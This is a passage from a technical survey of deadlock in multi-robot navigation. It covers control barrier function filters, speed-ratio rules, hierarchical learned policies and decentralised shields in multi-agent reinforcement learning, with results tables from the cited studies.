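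A robot away from its goal is always pulled toward it, so in a deadlock at least one other robot must be pushing back. Only robots at exactly the safety distance can push a stationary robot, so every deadlock lies on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0 and moving any closer would break the safety rule.

For two robots, the deadlocked positions all lie on the line through the two goals. These are a vanishingly small part of all possible positions, and in open space a slight sideways displacement can let the robots slide past each other. In tests by Grover and colleagues, pairs of small wheeled robots deadlocked only if they started out facing each other exactly. Sensor noise made that hard to arrange, so the researchers began their two-robot hardware test from a deadlocked position. Three robots deadlocked on hardware without being started that way. The two-robot case is the easiest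 to analyse but probably rare in open space. Walls change this, because robots in a doorway or a narrow aisle have no room to slide past each other.

Larger teams can get stuck in many more ways. Grover and colleagues count the patterns of which pairs of robots are at the safety distance from each other, and find 1 for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. For N robots there are at least ½(N + 1)(N − 1)! patterns, or almost two million for ten robots.

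### Turning around each other

The simplest remedy is a small random push. It gets the robots moving, but then the same filter takes over again, and nothing guarantees that they won't return to the deadlock. Grover and colleagues replace the push with a fixed manoeuvre:

1. The robots drive with the filter on. If the filtered control is almost zero and the robots are still away from their goals, they declare a deadlock.
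2. They turn around their common centre, keeping exactly the safety distance, until they have swapped places.
3. They switch the filter off and drive straight to their goals.

For two robots, Grover and colleagues prove that the distance between them never shrinks in the last step, so the robots arrive safely and don't deadlock again. The proof uses their earlier results on deadlock, which give the robots' distance and the line they are on at the start of the turn. From these, they can calculate where the turn will leave the robots.

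The robots need open floor to turn, and a doorway has too little. They must turn in the same direction and know how their goals lie relative to each other, and they have no margin for error during the turn. The three-robot version handles only the case in which each robot is at the safety distance from both others. It doesn't cover a chain in which the two outer robots are further apart, although Grover and colleagues never saw this in their tests. They leave teams of four or more to future work because there are so many possible patterns.

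### Changing speed before the doorway

Other researchers try to prevent the standstill. In their survey, Chandra and colleagues call a situation a "social mini-game" if every path one robot prefers conflicts with every path another prefers for longer than some minimum time. The situation doesn't count if one robot has an equally good path around the conflict. The usual examples are doorways, crossings, hallways and blind corners, typically with two to four robots.

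In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023) detect deadlocks by measuring the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. An angle near zero means the robots are about to reach the same place at the same time. If the angle falls below about 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the robots change their speeds but stay on their paths.

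The rule is that one robot must go at least twice as fast as the other. Suppose both robots have length l and are each a distance d from the doorway. To clear the doorway before the second robot arrives, the first must travel d + l while the second travels d, so the ratio of their speeds must be at least 1 + l/d. This minimum is 2 when d is one robot length. At four lengths, a ratio of 1.25 would be enough, so the fixed rule is conservative when the robots detect the conflict early. When they are closer than one length, a ratio of 2 is too small.

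The robots adopt the pair of speeds that satisfies the rule and is closest to their current speeds. If both are travelling at about 1 metre per second and one is slightly faster, the faster robot speeds up to 1.2 and the other slows down to 0.6. If their speeds are exactly equal, two solutions are equally close, and a central auction decides which robot goes first. Chandra and colleagues expect to need the auction only rarely.

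For robots that control their acceleration, the program can include the speed rule as a second barrier function, which makes the progress requirement another safety rule.

Chandra and colleagues compared methods in simulation with two robots. These are the results for the doorway:

| Method | Collisions | Deadlocks | Deviation from preferred path | Last arrival time ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
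| Three planners without a remedy for deadlock | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| Barrier filter with random pushes | 0% | 0% | 1.87 m | 2.68 |
| Planner with a keep-right rule | 0% | 0% | 0.16 m | 1.53 |
| CADRL, a learned policy | 50% | 0% | 1.00 m | 3.50 |
| Two-to-one speed rule | 0% | 0% | 0.09 m | 1.005 |

One of the three planners in the first row combines a barrier function with planning several steps ahead, so planning ahead wasn't enough to prevent the standstill. All three also deadlocked every time in a hallway and at a crossing. Random pushes worked here, though they aren't guaranteed to, and they sent the robots on long detours in an area only 3 metres wide. The last figure in the table is surprisingly low for a doorway that robots pass one at a time, with one moving at half the other's speed. The collision and deadlock counts are probably more reliable than the smoothness measures.

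In hardware tests, the researchers sent pairs of small cars through a doorway at five combinations of speeds. The cars got through in the three combinations that satisfied the rule and failed in the other two. A four-legged robot paired with a larger wheeled one gave similar results. The researchers couldn't pair either of these robots with a car, because their sensors didn't detect anything so small. Robots with different sensors can therefore fail even if their speeds satisfy the rule, because one may not detect the other.

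The method also works if only one side adjusts its speed. When a robot meets a person, the robot makes the whole change, either slowing to half the person's speed or accelerating to twice that speed, up to its own limit. The robot has to change its speed more than if both had adjusted.

The speed rule depends on each robot measuring the other's velocity. If two robots are moving at nearly the same speed and their measurements are noisy, each could calculate that it is the faster one, and both would speed up. Chandra and colleagues list sensor errors as an open problem. They found suitable speeds for three robots by experiment, in the ratio 1 to ½ to ⅓. They guarantee safety and progress only locally, in places such as doorways and crossings.

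### Robots that see only points

*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) applies the speed rule to simulated quadcopters that perceive their surroundings as a point cloud, the set of points measured by a laser scanner or depth camera. The barrier function is the squared distance to the nearest point minus the square of a 10-centimetre safety margin. A robot can compute it without a map and without recognising which points belong to another robot. The symmetry test also needs the other robot's velocity, which a single point cloud doesn't contain.

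Chen and Chandra tested two quadcopters at a doorway 30 centimetres wide and at a crossing, with 50 runs in each setting. Every run succeeded. In the doorway, the first robot arrived after 9.1 seconds and the second after 11.7, and the second passed through the opening at less than a third of the first one's speed. When the researchers removed the speed rule and kept the barrier function, every run in both settings ended in a collision.

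The barrier function was supposed to prevent collisions by itself. It probably failed because its constraint accounts only for the robot's own movement and treats the measured points as fixed. The simple theory also assumes that a quadcopter can change its velocity instantly, which it can't. So in this experiment, the rule for progress kept the robots safe too, by stopping them from reaching the doorway together.

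The 50 runs of each setting are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each of the six methods had the same outcome in all 50, so the runs probably differed very little. The results also depend heavily on implementation. The planner that combines a barrier function with looking ahead collided in every doorway run here, but deadlocked in every run of Chandra and colleagues' doorway.

### Deciding who gives way

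The speed rule leaves it to chance which robot goes first, whereas *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) lets the designer choose. The robots travel along straight corridors that cross in a conflict zone, and a central computer sets every robot's acceleration. Only one robot's centre may be inside the zone at a time. The zone's radius is a fixed margin plus the shortest stopping distance of any robot.

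The program minimises a weighted sum of two costs. The first, with weight ν, is the squared difference from the desired accelerations. The second, with weight 1 − ν, depends on a yielding matrix Q, whose entry qᵢⱼ describes robot i's precedence over robot j. For two robots with accelerations a₁ and a₂, the part of this cost that determines who yields is

a_min (q₁₂ − q₂₁)(a₁ − a₂),

where a_min is the strongest braking, a negative number. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the cost falls as a₁ rises above a₂, so robot 2 gives way.

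The weight ν determines how early robot 2 gives way. In the simulations, accelerations range from −3.4 to 3 metres per second squared, and both robots start from rest. With ν at 0.9, q₁₂ at 2 and q₂₁ at 1, the formulas give initial accelerations of 3.0 for robot 1 and 2.9 for robot 2, and robot 2 slows down only near the zone. With ν at 0.1, q₁₂ at 0.1 and q₂₁ at 0.05, the initial accelerations are 3.0 and 0.8, so robot 2 moves off more slowly and takes longer to get through.

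Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots cannot all stand still with zero acceleration before any of them has cleared the zone. This holds if every stationary robot's desired acceleration is positive and one robot has precedence over each of the others in the matrix. The proof uses the fact that braking has no effect on a stopped robot. The barrier condition therefore does not restrict the accelerations of stationary robots, and the costs alone determine them. Under the two conditions, the costs give the robot with precedence a positive acceleration, so it starts moving.

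Because braking is limited, no control can always satisfy the barrier condition exactly, so the program may miss it by some amount, called slack. Rostomyan and colleagues show that the slack has an upper limit, and they enlarge the safety margin to absorb it. In their simulations, the enlarged margin is 4 metres for robots with a radius of 1 metre. The method thus uses extra space to rule out deadlock.

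The order in the matrix is only a preference. In one simulation, robot 1 had precedence but broke down and braked 10 metres before the centre of the crossing, so robot 2, which had been giving way, went through first. If robot 1 breaks down inside the zone, robot 2 stops at the edge and waits there as long as the zone is blocked.

The theorem excludes one type of deadlock but doesn't prove that every robot arrives. It also assumes identical robots on fixed paths and a computer that knows all their states. The theory covers any number of robots, but the simulations involve only two and don't include measurement errors.

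### Why a standstill teaches so little

Engineers also put such filters behind learned policies, so that the policy outputs the desired control û and the robot carries out the filtered control u. If each robot in a head-on deadlock has its own filter, the filters reduce every forward command to zero. The next state and the reward are the same whether the policy outputs 0.1 or 2 metres per second, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one above the other. A collision penalty doesn't help, because the filter prevents the collision that would trigger it.

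Backing away changes the state, but with a sparse reward it is another bottleneck that the robots get no reward for passing, like the laser beams in Molinghen and Lenaerts's grid world. A reward for progress towards the goal initially misleads a robot, since backing away takes it further from its goal.

Learned policies have had mixed results. CADRL, which was trained with a sparse reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for coming too close to other robots, collided in half of the doorway tests. Chandra and colleagues also applied their speed ratios to learned policies in a simulator called SocialGym 2.0. Their robots succeeded in 76% of doorway trials and 96% of trials at a crossing, and they attribute the failures to randomness in the policies. They don't give success rates for the same policies without the speed ratios, so it is unclear how much the ratios helped.

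A rule that breaks the deadlock early should help robots learn from a sparse reward, because more episodes end with a robot reaching its goal. But the policy may never learn to give way by itself, so the team would still depend on the rule after training.

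## Learned flight policies behind a safety filter

A safety filter can leave two robots permanently stuck facing each other, and it can prevent a learning algorithm from detecting that anything is wrong. Researchers still put learned policies behind filters because policies that learn from collision penalties alone keep colliding. Whether the vehicles reach their destinations depends largely on how the filter handles several vehicles at once and whether the policy has learned to fly with the filter active.

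### A way to stop

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, let each simulated robot follow its learned policy only while a backup manoeuvre remained available. The backup was to brake as hard as possible and then stay put. They call a state recoverable if every robot can come to rest from it without a collision, and their algorithm checks this by simulating the braking for up to 120 steps. At each step it works as follows:

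1. It assumes that all robots follow their learned policies and checks whether the next state is recoverable.
2. If some robots could no longer stop safely, it switches those robots to the backup and checks again.
3. It repeats this, because a robot that brakes may now block another one.
4. If the check still fails but picks out no further robots to switch, all robots use the backup.

The last option always works, because the current state is recoverable. A team that starts at rest therefore stays safe forever, provided a central computer knows every robot's state and can predict its motion exactly.

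The tests used three or four robots and three or four obstacles, with results averaged over 500 episodes. Without a filter, robots in the most crowded setting stayed safe less than half the time, even though their reward included a collision penalty. With MAMPS, no robot became unsafe in any episode. A simpler filter, which made all robots brake as soon as one had to, was equally safe, but its robots in many cases reached their goals only about a tenth as often as with MAMPS.

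MAMPS brought nearly as many robots to their goals as the unfiltered policy did when there were three robots, but far fewer when there were four. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar think that four robots got in each other's way more often and so spent more time braking. Deadlock probably contributed too. Both the learned policies and the filter are deterministic, so if the filter rejects a move while all the robots are at rest, it will reject the same move at every later step. The backup never makes a robot reverse, and the policies were trained without the filter, so their training did not reward escaping the deadlocks it causes. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the filter reduced success, because an unfiltered robot that collided on the way still counted as reaching its goal.

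### Safe in pairs, unsafe in threes

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) studied small drones and air taxis, which are aircraft for short passenger flights in cities. Their filter starts by computing, for each pair of vehicles, the closest distance V the two will ever reach if both maneuver to stay as far apart as possible. If V is at least the required separation, the pair can stay safe indefinitely. The filter uses V minus the required separation as the control barrier function and changes the two vehicles' actions only as much as the barrier condition requires.

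This works for two air taxis on converging courses. In one example, a third aircraft joins them. Each pair still has a V above the required separation, but the aircraft come too close even though all of them try to avoid it. A turn away from one neighbour can be a turn towards another, so the constraints conflict, and none of the pairwise barrier functions detects this dead end.

An exact calculation for three aircraft would detect it, but would require a prohibitive amount of computation. Five numbers describe a pair of air taxis (two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each aircraft's speed), and Choi and colleagues computed V for all combinations within an hour. Describing three aircraft takes nine numbers. With 50 values for each number, the table would grow from about 300 million entries to about 2 quadrillion.

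They therefore look for a condition that rules out conflicts without this calculation. They compute a second distance, the closest approach when one vehicle avoids the other as well as it can while the other moves in the worst possible way. If this distance is large enough, the two can stay apart without cooperating. A vehicle has no conflicting constraints as long as at most one neighbour is close enough to need its cooperation. It coordinates with that neighbour, and all the others can keep clear of it whatever it does.

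They also use the worst case to derive a simple conflict distance, beyond which a neighbour never needs cooperation. It is 1 metre for drones that must stay half a metre apart, and about 1.4 kilometres for air taxis that must stay 670 metres apart. However, the proof considers one vehicle at a time, so it doesn't rule out two of that vehicle's neighbours getting in each other's way.

The theory allows vehicles with different dynamics, but each pair of vehicle types needs its own V. A fleet with three types would need six, counting pairs of the same type. The experiments used identical vehicles.

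### Learning to avoid crowds

In flight, each vehicle calculates the barrier function for every neighbour in range. The filter enforces only the constraint for the neighbour with the lowest value, which poses the most urgent danger. Because the filter ignores the other constraints, the policy has to keep the vehicle out of situations in which they matter.

Choi and colleagues train the policy for this in stages. During the first half of training there is no filter and no safety penalty, and the vehicles simply learn to follow their routes. Then the filter comes on, with a required separation that rises gradually from zero to its full value. The researchers also add a penalty, which applies only when at least two other vehicles are within the conflict distance. For each of these neighbours, it equals

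(conflict distance − distance) × distance × closing speed,

or zero if the neighbour isn't getting closer. Suppose two drones are each 0.7 metres from a third and approach it at 0.5 metres per second. The third drone's penalty is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. If one of the two retreats beyond 1 metre, the penalty drops to zero even if the other keeps coming, because the filter can handle a single pair. A conventional safety penalty applies to every violation, whereas this one leaves two drones free to pass each other closely.

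The researchers compared policies in simulation with the filter on to see which parts of the training mattered. Each drone had to pass three waypoints, some of which were shared. A drone was in a potential conflict when several neighbours were within the conflict distance.

| Training | Six drones: waypoints reached | Six drones: potential conflicts | Three drones: waypoints reached | Three drones: potential conflicts |
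|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% | 2.14 | 16.2% |
| Filter without gradual introduction | 2.20 | 17.1% | 2.17 | 13.4% |
| Filter introduced gradually | 2.33 | 16.9% | 2.78 | 11.8% |
| Same, with a penalty whenever the filter intervenes | 1.74 | 6.9% | 2.20 | 8.6% |
| Same, with the conflict penalty instead | 2.42 | 15.1% | 2.71 | 10.8% |

The filter kept the drones apart in all these tests, so the policies differed in how much progress the drones made. Training with the filter helped little unless the researchers introduced it gradually. Penalising interventions produced the fewest potential conflicts but also the least progress with six drones, probably because a drone can avoid interventions by staying away from the shared waypoints. The conflict penalty seems to have helped with six drones and not with three, but both differences are small compared with the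 variation between runs.

Choi and colleagues also trained their method and two others with four drones and tested them with eight. With their method, every drone reached its goal and no two came too close. DG-PPO, which learns a barrier function without a model of the drones' motion, also brought every drone to its goal, but drones were too close together in 9.1% of the recorded data. The third method, a filter with a conventional barrier function, had an arrival rate of 93%, and drones were too close together in 8.8% of the data. Each result comes from only 25 episodes.

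In a hardware trial, three Crazyflie quadcopters had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method. A policy trained without the filter but flown with it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using and that drone had to make another approach. Each time comes from a single recorded flight, and a motion-capture system was used in place of the drones' own sensors.

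### Aircraft that cannot stop

Air taxis in forward flight cannot stop as a fallback, since their wings need a speed of at least 60 knots. They also turn slowly. At the maximum rate of 0.1 radians per second, a full circle takes 63 seconds, so each missed waypoint causes a long delay. In such traffic, a loss of liveness shows up as detours and circling.

Choi and colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area with a required separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 metres). They tested two scenarios, one where eight routes merge into a single corridor and one where two corridors cross. "Too close" is the share of the recorded data in which aircraft were closer than the required separation.

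| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter introduced gradually | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Same, with the conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

At the crossing, training with the filter alone shortened the average trip by a fifth but more than doubled the violations. Adding the conflict penalty shortened trips further and brought the violations back down, because aircraft that keep out of crowds need fewer evasive turns. But the violations never reached zero, and the safety guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft.

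### What a filter hides during training

These experiments suggest that it is better to train with the filter, at least in the later stages. A policy trained without the filter may make plans that the filter then interrupts, as happened with the drone that missed its waypoint. The filter also prevents collisions during training, which matters if the training uses real robots.

However, a policy trained this way may rely on the filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, to train three simulated robots behind a filter. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

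The safety filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, as in a head-on deadlock, so the critic may rate even a dangerous proposal highly. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of getting out of one.

Removing the filter in Gadipudi and colleagues' system avoids relying on a central computer that needs every robot's position and proposed action. It also saves computation time. With 20 robots, each filter calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available per step, whereas a robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds regardless of team size.

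They keep the filter for training and teach the policy to imitate it, which they call distillation. The policy learns from two sources:

- **Executed actions.** The algorithm ignores the raw proposals and learns from the actions that the filter let through or corrected. It uses implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions that occur in the data, and the policy imitates the better ones more strongly.
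- **Invented near-collisions.** The algorithm places robots close to obstacles, walls or each other and heading towards them. A simple controller proposes to drive to the goal, the filter corrects the proposal, and the policy learns to give the corrected answer. No robot has to enter these states.

The simple controller also steers sideways around anything in the way, always in the same rotational direction. Two robots that meet head-on can therefore learn to pass each other, which a filter alone doesn't help them do.

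Removing parts of the method shows how each one affects safety and progress. The robots in this test control their acceleration and sense only their surroundings. They trained in teams of three, and the last two columns show the same policies with 16 robots and fewer obstacles. Robots that collided could evidently still be counted as having arrived.

| Training | 3 robots: episodes with a collision | 3 robots: arrived | 16 robots: episodes with a collision | 16 robots: arrived |
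|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Distillation provides the safety. Learning from rewards barely raises the arrival rate in the small team. In the large team it raises the rate by seven percentage points but also causes more collisions. When distillation had a fifth of its usual weight, the small team's arrival rate rose to 97.9% with no collisions, but 36% of episodes with 16 robots had a collision. A designer who tuned the weight only on the training task would see no reason to keep it high.

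Across all their training settings, Gadipudi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with local sensing, although a third of these involved only one robot. They also compared their method with CBF-RL, which penalises the policy for violating the barrier condition or triggering the filter. With three robots and four obstacles, CBF-RL brought at most 13% of robots to their goals, even with the filter on. This agrees with Choi and colleagues' result for penalised interventions. The likely reason is that every useful route through a crowded crossing leads towards another robot, so the penalty discourages progress.

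### How far a policy may err

A distilled policy imitates the filter imperfectly, but small errors need not add up to a collision. For robots that control their velocity directly, suppose the policy lets the barrier function h shrink faster than the barrier condition permits, by at most ν. Gadipudi and colleagues show that over a time step Δt

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(now) − Δt ν,

where α is the constant that determines how fast h may shrink. A robot that starts with h at zero or above therefore never falls below −ν/α, however long it drives. In their experiments α was 3 per second and the filter kept a margin of 7.5 centimetres around obstacles. The policy could thus exceed the permitted rate by up to 0.225 metres per second at every step without touching one.

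The training loss measures how far the policy deviates from the filter's outputs, and the researchers use it to derive an upper bound on the probability of a collision. The bound holds only if the generated states cover the situations the robots encounter. For robots that control their acceleration, errors from the finite time step can use up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on tests.

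Learned policies have also flown on Crazyflies without a safety filter, and 17 of 18 flights ended with every drone at its goal and no contact. Two of these flights had five drones, although the policy had trained with three. In the failed flight, two drones met in a narrow gap between obstacles, and the policy steered them closer together until they touched. In simulation, teams of up to eight had no collisions. With 20 robots at random starting positions, 3.3% of episodes had a collision, and over 99% of the robots reached their goals.

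The reward in this work is dense. Robots receive a large bonus on arrival, but also potential-based shaping for progress and a small reward for heading the right way. During training, the simple controller replaces the policy's proposals 30% of the time, so that the data always include some arrivals. The planner's solutions served the same purpose for the trains in Flatland.

### Subgoals above, safety below

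Another way to avoid the problem of hidden mistakes is to make the safe controller a permanent part of the system and train the policy to choose subgoals for it. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*. Every few steps, a learned policy gives each agent a subgoal, a position near its current one. A fixed controller then steers the agent towards the subgoal and keeps it clear of neighbours and obstacles.

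The controller represents each safety rule as an equation. For each neighbour, the squared distance minus the squared required distance must equal a non-negative number μ, and the controller allows only movements that keep this true. The required distance includes room for braking. The controller computes its output directly from a formula, so training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a version that solved a quadratic program at every step. The controller also never changes, so the learned policy doesn't have to keep adapting to it.

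In five of the six tasks, the safe controller alone left many agents short of their goals. For four of these tasks, the table shows the share that stayed safe and, after the slash, the share that stayed safe and also reached their goals:

| Task | Straight to the goal | With the safe controller | With learned subgoals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearDrone | 74.4% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |
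| LidarSpread | 32.2% / 32.2% | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0% / 59.2% | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
| LidarTarget | 62.4% / 59.9% | 98.8% / 71.0% | 99.7% / 71.9% |

In the LinearDrone task, the safe controller kept almost every drone safe, but more than half did not reach their goals. Learned subgoals more than doubled the number that did. They barely helped in LidarTarget, perhaps because each agent has its own fixed goal, whereas agents in LidarSpread have to divide the goals between them. The few remaining safety violations occur because the safety guarantee assumes continuous control, but the controller acts in discrete steps and considers only the nearest neighbours.

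In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) tested a similar hierarchy, mainly on simulated road traffic. The upper level chooses among five skills: cruising, speeding up, yielding and changing lanes to the left or right. The lower level carries out the chosen skill with a barrier-function filter and learns the filter's settings, such as the size of the safety zone around a car. In five kinds of traffic with 15 to 40 cars, 97% to 99% of the cars reached their destinations without crashing or leaving the road. For the best of four earlier methods, the figure ranged from 11% at a tollgate to 85% at a roundabout. A policy without a hierarchy never succeeded, whether the penalty weight was 1, 5 or 10.

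Even when the upper level picked skills at random, 65% to 94% of cars arrived, so the safe skills account for much of the success. Choosing skills well mainly saved time. At a bottleneck, it reduced the average time divided by the success rate from 923 to 241. The filter's settings mattered more than the choice of skills. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed the settings at the ends of their permitted ranges, the success rate dropped to 52% in one kind of traffic and to zero in the other four.

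### What a hierarchy does for sparse rewards

A hierarchy makes it easier to reach a distant reward by accident. Suppose an agent explores for 400 steps in random directions. If it picks a new direction at every step, it typically ends up about 20 steps from its start, the square root of 400. If it picks a subgoal and heads there for 25 steps before choosing again, it makes 16 moves of length 25 and ends up about 100 steps away. When it reaches the reward, the algorithm has to assign credit among 16 decisions instead of 400.

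Ready-made skills also reduce the number of decisions the upper level has to make. Giving way at a merge may take dozens of well-timed control actions, none of which is rewarded at the time, but with a yielding skill it takes one choice. The safe lower level also removes most of the expected collision penalty, because a bad choice by the upper level wastes time but rarely causes a crash. In the standstill calculation, that penalty made standing still the better option for a beginner.

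The hierarchy doesn't supply a reward where there is none, and subgoals can't help if the lower level deadlocks on the way to them. The experiments also don't establish how much the hierarchy helps. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the cars received rewards at every step, for example for driving forward and saving energy, and the lower level had its own reward for smooth driving. Guo and colleagues didn't test a learned policy that used the same safe controller without subgoals, so part of the gain may come from learning rather than from the hierarchy.

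## Shields that keep a team from its goal

The filter for air taxis checked aircraft in pairs, so it could miss a dead end that arises only when three aircraft interact. A shield rules out every dead end in its formal model before the agents start to move, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Researchers have therefore divided shields into smaller ones, which can forbid cooperation that a team needs to finish its task.

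### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for teams in four steps:

1. They translate the safety rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and enters a bad state at the moment of a violation.
2. They describe the environment with a second automaton. This model can be coarse. To prevent collisions, it only has to record how each joint action changes the agents' relative positions.
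3. They combine the two into a game. The environment decides what the agents observe, and the agents, acting as a single player, respond with a joint action.
4. They solve the game. Starting from all states without a violation, the algorithm removes every state from which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then allows only joint actions that stay within the remaining states.

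In their example, two agents move along a row of six cells. If one is in cell 2 and the other in cell 4, the shield doesn't let them both move to cell 3. If they are next to each other and one tries to enter the other's cell, the shield makes it stay and gives it a small penalty.

The repetition in step 4 finds dead ends. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 3 cells per step and can change its speed by 1 before each move. With two free cells ahead, it can slow to 2 and just avoid the wall, but its next move must cover at least one cell, so it crashes. The first round removes the state "no free cells, speed 2". The second round removes "two free cells, speed 3", because the only move that avoids an immediate crash leads to the state already removed. The shield therefore never lets the robot travel at speed 3 with fewer than three free cells ahead.

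The calculation ensures that the agents always have a safe action, but two agents that need to swap ends of the row could still block each other forever, like the robots that use a barrier filter.

### From one shield to one per agent

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried collision penalties on four small maps with two agents each. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns as if it were alone, higher penalties didn't reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps the agents gave up on their targets. The researchers then added shields to CQ-learning, in which agents take each other into account only where conflicts arise. The table shows the average number of steps to the targets:

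| Map | Shortest possible | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions. The central shield also shortened the trips on three maps, possibly because the agents no longer learned from trips disrupted by collisions. But the researchers couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

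Each factored shield monitors one area, here a block of three by three cells. To cross a border, an agent needs approval from the shields on both sides, and it waits if either blocks the move. These delays may explain why factored shields were slower than the central one on every map. Factored shields do work for larger teams. In a task where four agents had to cross paths, they prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while unshielded agents collided more than 14,000 times but earned more reward.

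Factored shields still require agents to communicate with the shields and the shields to coordinate with each other. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes these requirements by giving each agent its own shield. Every combination of individually allowed actions must be safe, and each agent must be able to track the shield's state without knowing what the others have just done.

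Their algorithm starts from a central shield. In each state, the algorithm picks one safe joint action, then tries to add more actions for one agent at a time. It adds an action only if every new combination is safe and leaves the shield's next state unambiguous. When agents compete for the same space, one gets the right of way and the others must yield. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (Melcer, 2025) compares this to drivers at a stop sign, who all know the order of priority in advance.

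For two agents with five actions each, the central shield allowed an average of 23.3 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.1. This small average loss is somewhat misleading because the separate shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together, which is when they need to coordinate. The agents earned 100 only when both had reached their goals and lost 1 at every other step. From random starting positions, separate shields led to clearly lower returns on two of the four maps (80 instead of 88, and 73 instead of 78), though Melcer and colleagues describe the two kinds of shield as comparable in performance.

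A stricter shield can also help. In another task, two particles had momentum but could observe only their relative position. They earned more reward with separate shields, which are stricter, than with a central one (83 compared with 71 from fixed starting positions). Perhaps having fewer options helped them coordinate.

All agents must have the same safety-relevant information, which is a problem for teams whose agents have different sensors. If an agent doesn't know the exact state, it has to consider what its teammate might believe, including what the teammate might believe about it. Melcer describes a workaround that uses a logical constraint solver to look for a set of safe actions for every possible observation of every agent. If the solver finds none, the agents can also use their recent observations, but the computing time can grow exponentially. No algorithm can solve every case,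 because the problem is closely related to one that is provably undecidable. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports shields for such teams that prevented all collisions while agents still reached their goals at a high rate.

### Promises in a fixed order

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute each agent's shield from only the variables that the agent observes, without computing a central shield. A shield that uses only those variables does not always exist.

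Their main example is a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. The upper limit makes progress part of the safety rule, since a car that stands still while the others drive on will eventually be too far behind. Each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Only the last car can guarantee its own safety, because any other car might be hit from behind and left standing.

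The solution is to let each car rely on guarantees about the other cars' behavior. The last car's guarantee is that it won't hit the car in front, and this requires no assumptions about the other cars. The car in front can then rule out a collision from behind and provide the same guarantee to the next car. The guarantees have to follow a fixed order so that no two cars' guarantees depend on each other.

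Separate shields take far less time to compute than a central one. A central shield for three cars, one of which the environment controlled, was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the upper limit cut to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full rule, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and nine cars could use copies of it.

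Brorholt and colleagues then trained policies for ten cars, with a cost equal to the sum of all distances between them. Assuming each distance counts once per second, the shielded cars learned to follow at an average of about 29 metres, compared with 80 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best MAPPO policy, which had no shield, averaged about 19 metres but risked a crash. A penalty for unsafe states did not prevent violations, even after the researchers tuned its size.

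The method also works for a chemical plant with ten storage units in different roles. Unit 9 supplies a consumer and must not run empty, but it can't guarantee this alone because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. It can if the units that feed it are also guaranteed not to run empty. The researchers had to write all these guarantees themselves, which they call "an art".

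### An action that needs a promise

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show what a team can lose without promises. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is for both to choose 1:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | Safe | Safe |
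| Agent 1 chooses 1 | Safe, highest team reward | Unsafe |

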